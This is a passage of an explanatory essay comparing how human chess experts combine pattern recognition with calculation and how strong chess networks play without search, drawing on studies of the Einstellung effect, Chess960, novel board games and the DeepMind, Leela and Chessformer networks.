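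Gobet's expectation is questionable because the number of positions in a search multiplies with each extra half-move. Someone who examines three moves in every position loses fewer than two half-moves of depth when the time falls to a sixth, so a player who relied entirely on search might still play fairly well too. The method also detects only gross errors, and Gobet points out that top players more often lose by accumulating small ones. Finally, half a minute is plenty of time to calculate a short line.

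### Judging a position in five seconds

De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested how much experts can take in during those first five seconds. A fixed limit also prevents the long thinks that occur in blitz, where players sometimes spend more than 90 seconds on one move.

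Earlier evidence had been mixed. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall found in 1988 that masters maintained the quality of their moves when they had about five seconds for each, while class B players did not. But the researchers measured quality by the opinions of two grandmasters, whose scores did not separate the masters from the class B players even at normal speed.

Chassy and colleagues recruited 63 players rated from about 2000 to over 2800. Eight were above 2700, at a time when only 39 people in the world were. The players saw each of 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds, then judged which side was better on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The chess program Fritz 12 supplied the reference answers. None of the positions had a king in check or facing checkmate, so spotting a quick win was not enough.

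The average error was 1.58 steps for candidate masters, 1.52 for masters, 1.39 for international players and 1.17 for the world-class group. Elo rating explained 44% of the variance in error. Stronger players did not take longer to answer, so their advantage did not come from extra thinking.

Like Burns's 81%, the 44% describes differences between players, not how good their judgments were. To measure that, we can compare their errors with those of simple guessing. The test had the same number of positions at each step of the scale, so random answers would miss by 2.29 steps on average, and always answering "equal" would miss by 1.71. Candidate masters' average error was only 8% smaller than that of always answering "equal", and world-class players' was 32% smaller. The players didn't know how the positions were distributed, and Fritz's threshold between a small and a clear advantage may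 differ from a human's. Even so, the judgments world-class players made in five seconds were still far from Fritz's.

Players also did worse on crowded boards. Their average error was 1.50 steps with about 25 pieces, against 1.31 with about 16. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart held that experts grasp a situation as a whole, without first identifying its parts, which implies that the number of pieces should make no difference. Gobet and Chassy think experts build their view from chunks and templates, which takes longer when there are more of them. The result favours their account. But crowded positions also had more legal moves, about 40 against 29, and the correct judgment may have depended more often on calculation.

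Errors were largest where one side had a decisive advantage. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts get less practice with such positions because players usually resign once they are clearly lost. This would fit the idea that learned judgment is biased towards the usual answer. But the scale alone can produce this pattern. An answer can miss by up to six steps when the truth is at one end but by only three when it is in the middle, so even random answers would have larger errors on average at the ends.

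In an experiment that Chassy and colleagues describe, Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Stronger players had better first moves, but in complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first move.

### Practice also deepens planning

Chess is too complicated for researchers to model a player's search in detail. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can learn them all.

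The team fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a board by counting features such as unfinished rows, grows a tree of future moves in the most promising direction, and drops moves that look poor. It also misses some features at random, as an inattentive person might. *Planning depth* is the length of the best line in the tree, counting moves by both players. The model predicted 41% of the moves in games between people, far better than chance. The parts of the board it searched were also similar to where players looked.

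Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their strength rose by about 90 Elo points, and their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. The team attributes 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The way players weighed the features got slightly worse. Players moved faster in later sessions, so the improvement did not come from taking more time to think.

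Depth grew in the same way among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. At first they judged the features less well than the people in the laboratory did, but in their case this judgment improved along with depth.

The depth estimates in this research depend on the model. The team's estimates of four to six moves are higher than players' own reports, and they fall if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. Estimated depth still increased with practice under this change and several others. The team also compared their model with 22 alternatives and found that they needed tree search to predict people's choices well.

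In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but their results did not improve. According to the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), written from the pattern-recognition side, accepts that the players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study searched deeper as they improved, but describes the game as relatively simple. Van Opheusden and colleagues themselves expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess and Go, where many useful features are far from obvious. They also found that experts were better at reconstructing from memory the features that their model uses to judge a board. Their explanation is that a player who recognises those features faster can evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

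### How experts combine the two

On this explanation, better recognition makes search faster. Gobet built the same idea into SEARCH, a computer model of chess players introduced in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. In a version with 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, templates suggested 62% of the moves the model considered while looking ahead. Smaller chunks suggested 23%, and general rules of thumb suggested the remaining 15%. These shares come from a simulation because nobody can directly observe why a grandmaster thinks of a move.

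Stored patterns can also shorten a search, because a player who knows how to judge the position at the end of a line can stop calculating there. Gobet suggests that improving players first learn which moves go with which patterns, and later learn to judge the resulting positions. Search depth would then rise with skill but fall among the very best players, as it does in Saariluoma's data.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme outside chess, called *plan-until-habit*. A person looks a few steps ahead, then uses past experience to estimate how good the resulting situation is. A chess program's learned value function makes the same kind of estimate.

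In familiar positions, then, experts use recognition to choose which moves to examine and to judge the positions they lead to, and they use calculation to check the lines in between. This works well with very little search, as the 58 positions of the Swiss masters show. But it also makes an expert's calculation depend on experience, so a player who thinks only of familiar moves may never calculate the right one.

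Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, a familiar one and a shorter, less common one. They usually chose the familiar one. Both sequences won, so this choice only made the game a few moves longer.

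## What do people do in situations that are new to them?

Saariluoma asked players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, so they had little reason to keep looking once they saw the familiar one. Later experimenters gave players time to look further and told them to do so. Other researchers have shuffled the pieces or changed the rules, so that a player's experience fits the situation less well.

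### When the familiar answer works

In the *Einstellung effect*, a method that works keeps people from finding a better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes the classic demonstration, a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jugs. For example, with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the 127-unit jug, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice.

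*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that after five problems with the same solution, over 80% of people kept using it on two problems that also had a shorter one. When only the shorter method would work, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the five practice problems.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet then tested 34 strong chess players on a position with two forced checkmates. One was a *smothered mate* in five moves, a famous pattern in which White sacrifices the queen to block the king's escape and then gives checkmate with a knight. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

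| Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (6) | 100% | not needed |
| International masters (6) | 50% | 100% |
| Masters (11) | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters (11) | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (8) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (8) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (8) | not tested | 0% |

International masters did about as well when the smothered mate was available as class A players did when it wasn't. In the same comparison, masters matched class B players, and candidate masters matched class C players. The groups in each pair are about 600 Elo points apart in skill, though the groups are small.

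All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. They typically searched for only 7 to 10 seconds, whether or not they found it, so Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the successful players did not simply try harder. But when the smothered mate was ruled out, masters needed 44 seconds on average to find the shorter mate, and candidate masters needed two minutes. For most of them, 7 to 10 seconds would probably have been too short even without the distraction. Part of the effect may therefore come from stopping too soon, because a player who already has a winning line has little reason to keep looking.

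Eye tracking suggests that more time might not have been enough by itself. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes experiments in which experts' first idea kept drawing their gaze to the parts of the board that mattered for it and away from the rest. This happened even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eyes and found the same bias in attention. But when the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and they gradually stopped looking at the squares connected with it. Checking a familiar move can reveal that it fails, but not that a better one exists.

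In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used more ordinary positions and asked players to find the best move within five minutes. In four of the positions, a familiar move gave an advantage, but a less familiar one gave a greater advantage. International masters and grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. These rates were again similar to those of players rated about 600 points lower who saw the positions without the familiar solution. In a fifth, easier position, all of these experts found the best move.

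The third experiment tested whether experts could tell when an exception they had learned no longer applied. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three similar positions. All twelve knew that a standard plan worked in the first and failed in the second because a bishop stood on a different square. In the third position, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most players considered the plan but judged it bad. The grandmasters who succeeded were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back and examined the plan more closely.

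Players often abandon their first idea when they have time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports further results from Moxley and colleagues' comparison of players' first and final moves. On easy positions, the stronger players (average rating 2194) kept their first move 73% of the time and the weaker players (average rating 1836) 50%. On hard positions, the stronger players kept it 22% of the time and the weaker players 25%, and both groups tended to improve on their first move. A hard position is not necessarily a novel one, but these results show that experts can be much less likely to keep their first idea when the problem is hard.

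### When the familiar structure is gone

Placing chess pieces at random removes most of the patterns that players know. In Chase and Simon's experiments, a master who saw such a board briefly reproduced it hardly any better than a novice. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that later studies found a small advantage for stronger players, whether they saw the board for one second or for a minute.

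The advantage also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined studies from several fields and found a moderate correlation between expertise and memory for random material. They argue that random material still contains a few small patterns by chance, and that experts recognize more of them because they know more patterns. *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* offers another possible explanation, that experts actively search random boards for pieces they can group. One player, for instance, noticed three white pawns in a diagonal line, which has no particular meaning in chess.

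Players' recall also got worse after less drastic changes, such as mirroring an ordinary position or swapping the quarters of the board, according to Gobet and Charness. These changes kept many of the relations between pieces, so players' knowledge seems to depend partly on the exact squares where a pattern usually occurs.

Remembering a board is not the same as playing from it, however, as Holding and Reynolds's experiment with random positions showed.

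Real games of Fischer random chess (Chess960), which has 960 starting positions, provide evidence of what people do in new situations. Knowledge of standard openings is a poor guide in these games, because a first move's strength in standard chess explains less than 6% of the variation in its strength across the 960 positions.

In *The Memory Premium*, Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025) studied the first move that about 147,000 players made in their first Chess960 game on the website Lichess. Half of the players had played more than 276 standard games there. The researchers counted a move as remembered if the player had ever opened a standard game with it. They compared players who had the same move available in the same starting position and remembered the same number of other moves.

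Players chose a move about 4.5 percentage points more often if they remembered it, which is a large difference given that they chose an average move only about 5% of the time. They chose a very good move (95th percentile of quality) only 3.2 points more often than a very bad one (5th percentile).

Players who have used a move before may like that style of play, so Salant and colleagues also tracked individual players over time. After a player first tried a move in standard chess, its use in Chess960 rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. This is better evidence that memory itself affects the choice, but the effect is much smaller. Salant and colleagues point out that a single use leaves only a weak memory, and that by then the players had typically played about 16 games of Chess960. Lasting personal taste could also explain some of the difference.

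The preference for remembered moves was strongest when many pieces stood on their usual squares. It weakened with practice, but only to about 2.5 points after 25 games, and stayed near that level for the next 25. This resembles the limited-capacity theory described earlier, in which an agent's usual actions still influence its choices even when other actions are better.

But relying on memory did little harm. A first move that was 0.3 pawns better raised the chance of winning by only about one percentage point. On average, players did better with a remembered move than with another move, except in the starting positions least like the standard one. A laboratory experiment by Salant and colleagues suggests that people use memory to choose which moves to think about carefully, much as experts do in familiar positions.

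These results cover only the first move, so they don't measure how much playing strength people lose in Chess960. The players lost 61% of these games, but some of their opponents may already have known the variant. We therefore can't use these results to compare people's loss of strength with the drop that Ruoss and colleagues measured for their smallest network.

Changing the rules of a game can disrupt experts more than novices. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which Frensch and Sternberg had people play modified versions of bridge against a computer. Experts still did better than novices, but deep changes to the game's structure disrupted them more, while novices were more affected by changes in appearance. Bilalić and colleagues object that this is little evidence about whether experts are inflexible, since a bridge expert is not an expert in a different game. But the study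 does show that some knowledge carries over to the new game and some of it gets in the way.

### Playing a game for the first time

If experience is of limited use under new rules, people need another way to choose a move. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied this with 121 two-player board games and over 1,000 participants. Almost all the games were new to the participants, but they were variations on tic-tac-toe. The size of the board and the length of the line varied. In some games only diagonal lines counted, in some one player had an extra move at the start, and in others the first player to make a line lost.

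The team proposes that people choose moves by a simple calculation. Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks one move ahead and gives each possible move a score:

score = 2^n₁ + 2^n₂ + 2^(1 − ξ)

Here n₁ is the length of the longest unbroken line the move would make, counting only lines that could still grow into a win. The number n₂ is the length of the line the opponent could make by playing on the same square, minus one half because people tend to favour attack over defence. The distance from the centre of the board, ξ, runs from 0 to 1. In a game where four in a row wins, making a line of three adds 8 points, stopping the opponent from making one adds about 5.7, and making a line of two adds 4. A winning move gets a bonus, and the half is not subtracted for a move that stops an immediate win.

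The model chooses each move at random, with probability proportional to e^score, so a move that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

To judge a whole game, the model plays about six games against itself in this way and averages the results, counting a win for the first player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The team chose six because that number best reproduced how much people's judgments differed. The average of six games is only a rough estimate, typically off by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 if each player has a 50% chance of winning.

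In the first test, 238 people read the rules of ten new games and estimated how likely each was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. They had to spend at least a minute on each game and could try out moves on an empty board on the screen, so some of them may have done more than imagine the play. The team compared their average judgments with the predictions of several models, using R², the share of the variation between games that a model accounts for:

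| Model | R² with people's judgments |
|---|---|
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.81 |
| Model searching about five moves deep | 0.65 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.60 |
| Intuitive Gamer, always playing its top-scoring move | 0.53 |
| Random play | 0.47 |

No model could be expected to do much better than 0.81, because the judgments of one half of the participants predicted those of the other half with an R² of 0.82. The same simulations also helped to predict how much fun another 246 people expected the games to be. For this, Collins and colleagues used three features of the simulations: how balanced the game was, how long it lasted and how often the Intuitive Gamer beat a random player.

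In the second test, 302 people played five new games and tic-tac-toe, once each, against another participant. They had no time limit and earned 50 cents for every win. The data cover 1,808 matches (apparently counting each match once per player) and 9,892 moves. On a geometric average, the Intuitive Gamer assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the deeper model did, and about twice their probability under random play. This advantage is clear, but the Intuitive Gamer still leaves much of what people did unexplained. Late in the games, when fewer moves were left, models that searched further did about as well as the Intuitive Gamer.

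In the third test, 314 people watched recordings of these matches and predicted the next move at three points in each. They could divide five clicks among the squares to show how confident they were. The Intuitive Gamer again came closest to their answers. The deeper model, which did worse than random guessing, often favoured strong moves that would not occur to a beginner, and when it calculated that a loss was certain, it spread its probability over many squares.

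The Intuitive Gamer compared less well with the other models on games in which making a line loses. In one such position from the prediction test, people's guesses were more spread out than the predictions of either the Intuitive Gamer or the deeper model. This may be because people have no ready idea of what progress looks like when the aim is to avoid something.

This kind of fast judgment differs from the stored intuition of a chess master. If diagonal lines no longer count under a new rule, the Intuitive Gamer leaves them out of its scores without retraining. A master's sense of a position, like a trained network's evaluation, comes from past examples and does not adjust automatically when a rule changes. The Intuitive Gamer also looks ahead in a limited way. It examines the result of each possible move and judges a game by simulating several complete plays of it.

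The scoring rule still reflects some experience. It counts longer lines as progress and treats blocking and central squares as valuable. People can learn all of this from tic-tac-toe and similar games. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the games were new but belonged to a familiar genre. They leave open which rules of thumb would work for games such as chess and Go, or for an entirely unfamiliar kind of game.

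A model can also fit people's choices well even if those choices are not the best ones. The deeper model predicts beginners less well, but its play is closer to optimal. For 78 of the games, the team could calculate or estimate the result of perfect play, and people's judgments matched it with an R² of 0.62. That is respectable for about a minute's thought about an unfamiliar game, though well short of perfect. The Intuitive Gamer needs about 1/500 as many board evaluations as the deeper model, so such judgments may be good for the effort they take.

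Collins and colleagues adapted the deeper model from one that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to people with hours of practice at a single game. Together, the two studies suggest that people look only a little way ahead in a new game and plan further ahead as they learn it. However, Collins and colleagues mainly compared looking one move ahead with looking about five ahead, so many beginners may look two or three moves ahead.

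### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their views on expert intuition in 2009. They expected to disagree, since Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successful intuitions of experienced people. They agreed that an intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that such learning needs immediate and accurate feedback.

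A new situation can meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition, regularity, without meeting the second, practice. Chess960 is as regular as standard chess, but a first-time player hasn't practiced most of its starting positions. The player can still use knowledge that carries over, such as how to count material or spot a simple threat. However, the two conditions aren't enough to determine how much knowledge carries over, because almost every chess position is new in some respect.

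The Einstellung experiments also show how feedback can fail. A player who wins by smothered mate gets no sign that a shorter win existed, so has no reason to look longer next time. In the same research, twelve experts who had seen both solutions predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, but only 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters did.

Kahneman and Klein also concluded that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is right. This matters most in new situations, where a person may feel as confident as in familiar ones but with less reason. Vidulich and Tsang give the example of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 hours of flying experience between them. The pilots did not recognise that their approach was outside the safety limits or carry out the required response, and the plane crashed and people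 died. Clewley and Nixon, cited by Vidulich and Tsang, suggest that training built around typical events can leave pilots poorly prepared to recognise atypical ones.

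## How strong are chess networks that play without search?

A network without a search program chooses every move by learned judgment, whereas a person with five seconds to judge a position may still calculate a short line. The network's results therefore measure more directly how far judgment can go. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best-known test in 2024, and later researchers mostly compare their results with it.

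### Copying Stockfish into a network

The team took positions from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023, removed duplicates, and scored them with Stockfish. They published the resulting 15.3 billion move scores as a dataset called ChessBench. Their largest network is a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters. For each candidate move, it assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chance, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. The move's score is the average winning chance, weighted by these probabilities.

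The team also compared the three training targets by having smaller networks, trained on a million games, play one another. The network trained to score moves was 235 Elo points ahead of one trained to score positions and 492 points ahead of one trained to predict the move Stockfish chose. But the move-scoring network had more training data, because a game supplies about 30 times as many move scores as positions. When every network had 40 million training examples, scoring moves and scoring positions worked about equally well, and both still beat predicting Stockfish's move by about 250 points.

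The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, but only 2299 in 228 games played mostly against other programs. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

### What search adds to the same network

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. Each pair of programs played 400 games from standard openings.

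| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

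Leela's rating was 566 points higher with search than with its policy network alone. Under the Elo formula, the policy network would score about 4% against the full program, although both use the same trained network.

Leela's value network does better alone, but would still score only about 7% against the full program. Both take about the same time per move, so for equal thinking time, search added 440 Elo points over looking one move ahead. However, the value network would have been faster if it had scored the moves all at once instead of one by one.

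The DeepMind transformer finished 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish it learned from, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9%. The gap was much smaller on puzzles, where the transformer failed 4.6% and Stockfish 0.2%, but a player faces many decisions in a game, so failures can add up. The transformer also solved far more puzzles than Leela's policy network, yet their tournament ratings were almost the same, which is another sign that puzzle results can be a poor guide to playing strength.

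Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how the benefit depends on the amount of search. Braun trained a small, 6.3-million-parameter network through self-play for two and a half days, then tested it in matches against Stockfish.

| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy network alone) | 1658 |
| 100 | 2456 |
| 1,000 | 2925 |
| 10,000 | 3114 |
| 100,000 | 3251 |

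The first 100 searches added 798 points, about as many as the next 99,900. These ratings aren't directly comparable with those from the DeepMind tournament, which used a different scale. Still, a few hundred searches raised the rating of Braun's small network the most, AlphaZero's less and Leela's the least, which suggests that networks with better judgment make fewer mistakes for search to correct.

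### Playing without a plan

The DeepMind player chooses each move from the current board alone, with no memory of the line it was following, and this causes trouble when it is winning easily. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however long it took, so nothing in the training favors a quick one. In one game, the smallest DeepMind network chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. That would still have won, but on the next move the network might choose yet another winning line, and it can keep switching until it draws or even makes a losing mistake.

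As described earlier, the team let Stockfish choose among the best moves once a game was clearly won. A search engine therefore helped finish some of the games behind the Lichess ratings, although the network had to reach the winning positions by itself.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) removed the need for this help in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a transformer to list the values of the moves and then name the one a game engine would choose, which taught it to break ties between winning moves. They report that it reliably finishes won games, so drifting seems to come from the training data rather than from any basic limit on play without search.

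The network also can't detect repetitions. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains no record of earlier positions. The team added a check that scores any move that would complete a repetition as a draw, but it can't detect that an opponent is about to force a repetition. Leela's networks receive the previous seven positions as well as the current one, so this weakness is also specific to the DeepMind design.

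Chess masters who studied the games found that most of the network's losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder in each game, such as one that lost its bishop on h3. In another game, the network, playing Black, captured a knight with its rook and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. After two more captures on the same square, White's queen won a black knight by attacking it while giving check. Just one move after its rook capture, the network had also rated White's position as better. A search could have used that later rating before choosing the move. The network still won the game because its opponent made mistakes later.

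A network's judgment can also be right where a deep search is wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela, behind against Stockfish, built a *fortress*, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break through. The paper's 240-million-parameter network gave the only saving move a probability of 93% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish had searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Probably none of the lines Stockfish could search led to a visible change, so searching deeper kept returning the same misleading evaluation. The network, by contrast, had learned from the results of complete games.

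### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

Ruoss and colleagues described the rating of 2895 as grandmaster level. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, but Lichess ratings use a different scale. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, a post on the paper, guessed that Lichess ratings were 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings at equal skill, with a wider gap at the top. Sadler (2024), a grandmaster rated between 2600 and 2700, estimated in *The Google Searchless chess engine* that 2895 might correspond to about 2500. He had heard that a player of his strength should have about 3000 in Lichess blitz. A commenter on the sceptical post thought 2895 indicated a stronger player, because most grandmasters have Lichess blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800.

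The choice of opponents was another problem. Lichess doesn't match people with bots automatically, so the network played only people who had chosen to challenge one, and Sadler thought the opponents in the published games were not very strong. The much lower rating against programs added to the doubts. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for it:

- People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and may be saved by the network's drifting.
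- People and bots on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- Programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Members of the DeepMind team responded to the post by saying that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against people, from beginners to grandmasters. They added that some opponents with low ratings were much stronger players using second accounts. The critic accepted this and updated the post to say that the bot was as good as described. The 6–0 score is good evidence of the bot's strength in blitz, because if two players were equal and never drew, a given player would win all six games in only one of 64 matches on average.

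But it is weak evidence of strength in slow games. A person can use extra time to calculate, but extra time doesn't change a search-free policy's move. Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters blunder less often in slow games. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks at the time limits of classical tournaments. They point out that the only reported games against people outside Lichess are a 5–0 result against a player rated about 2100. That result comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

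In a larger sample, Sadler himself played 101 games against an older Leela network that played without search. He scored 78%, which implies that the network was about 220 points weaker than him. He estimated its strength at 2450 to 2550 but called the figure unreliable. He expected a match against a newer Leela network to be much closer.

Critics also complained that the first version of the DeepMind paper ignored Leela. The final version includes it, and Leela's value network alone finished 119 points ahead of the DeepMind transformer. Leela's developers were already using stronger networks by then. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the policy of a newer model, BT4, was 270 points stronger than their best convolutional network, an older type of design. The DeepMind result was therefore not a record for search-free chess. It is interesting because it shows how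 much a fairly standard transformer could learn by copying a search engine's evaluations.

### Stronger networks since 2024

Later networks reached higher ratings with far less computation, largely because their design suits the chessboard. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares are relevant to one another in the current position, such as those a rook's move apart. The network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters and learned from games that Leela had played against itself with search.

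| Player without search | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's convolutional network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela's convolutional network, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela-CF, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |

Monroe and colleagues fixed the DeepMind transformer's rating at 2299, as Ruoss and colleagues had, so the two tournaments can be roughly compared. Leela-CF's value network is 167 points stronger than the transformer, but still about 390 points weaker than Leela was in 2024 with 400 simulations and an older network. The full Leela program gained over 100 points when Monroe and colleagues put Leela-CF into it, and it went on to beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Better judgment makes search stronger too, so programs that search have improved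 along with the search-free players.

However, ratings depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested the DeepMind networks in 1,000-game matches against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. The smallest network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2403, up from 2025 in the original tournament. The middle-sized network was rated 2584, higher than the largest at 2505. A player rated 2584 should score about 97% against a 2000-rated opponent, so a few extra losses can change the estimate considerably.

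Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve Leela's BT4 network by training it further on games it played against itself without search. Leela's networks learn to imitate a search, but a move chosen with search may not be the best guide for a player that cannot search afterwards. The best version gained 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8, though this is probably an overestimate because the team picked it from many versions. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%.

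Most of the improvement came in positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the puzzle positions it got wrong, the right move was its second choice. But in 390 positions it had given the right move a probability below 5%, and further training corrected none of them. A network that learns only from the moves it tries will rarely discover a move to which it gives such a low probability.

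The same team tested how far ahead a forced checkmate could be before BT4 missed it. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move kept the forced mate.

| Checkmate in | Puzzles solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer checkmates require more correct moves, which explains part of the decline. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that, after a correct first move, the rest is as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter. Dividing each rate by the one above it then gives the accuracy on the first move alone: 99% for a mate in two, 94% in three, 83% in four and 75% in five. So the first move also gets harder to find as the checkmate gets further away. This fits the argument that a fixed number of layers limits the length of the chain of dependent moves a network can work out, though long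 forced mates may also be rarer in the training data. A failed puzzle doesn't always mean a lost game, because the network may have chosen a slower way to win.

When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the highest in their study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. They attribute the drop to training on a fixed set of positions that differ from those the network reaches in its own games.

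### More data and more layers

Ruoss and colleagues also tested whether larger networks and more data would close the gap with Stockfish. In their tournament, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, and doubling the size from there added only 40. More data helped networks of every size. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on their training positions while getting worse on new ones. This did not happen with 100,000 games or more.

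Giving Stockfish more time per move barely changed the results of a 9-million-parameter network trained on its scores. The network solved 84.0% of puzzles when Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% when it had half a second. At this size, the main limit seems to be how much the network can learn from Stockfish.

The mix of positions mattered much more. With duplicates removed, a common opening position counts no more in training than one that occurred once. A network trained on positions as often as they occur in real games had a puzzle accuracy of 49.9%, compared with 83.3% for one trained without duplicates. This fits the earlier argument that training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones.

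The team also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. The number of layers limits how long a calculation the network can do internally.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The gains from adding layers stopped at about 16. More depth might still help, because the deeper networks had to be narrower to keep the same number of parameters, and they learned from only a tenth of the games. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether closing the remaining gap would take greater scale or a different design.

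### New positions from familiar games

Most positions in these tests were new to the networks, but not very different from those in training. Only 1.3% of the starting positions in the DeepMind puzzles also appeared in the training data. However, both the puzzles and the training games came from Lichess, and the tournament games began with standard openings. A new position from such a game usually has familiar pawn structures, threats and arrangements of pieces. The usual rules of thumb, such as the value of a queen, also hold about as often as they did in training.

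A network can fail consistently in rare positions with little effect on its rating, because the rating averages over many games. Suppose a network always loses from a certain kind of position, which comes up in 2% of its games against equal opponents. Its average score falls from 50% to 49%, which lowers its rating by about 7 Elo points. That is less than the margin of error for every network rating in the tournaments above.

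## Do networks without search look ahead internally?

A rating measures how well a search-free network plays, not how it chooses a move. The network might choose a sacrifice because the position looks like others in which a sacrifice worked, or because its layers represent the checkmate that follows. The difference matters most in novel positions, where resemblance to past examples is a poor guide.

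### Three tests for future moves

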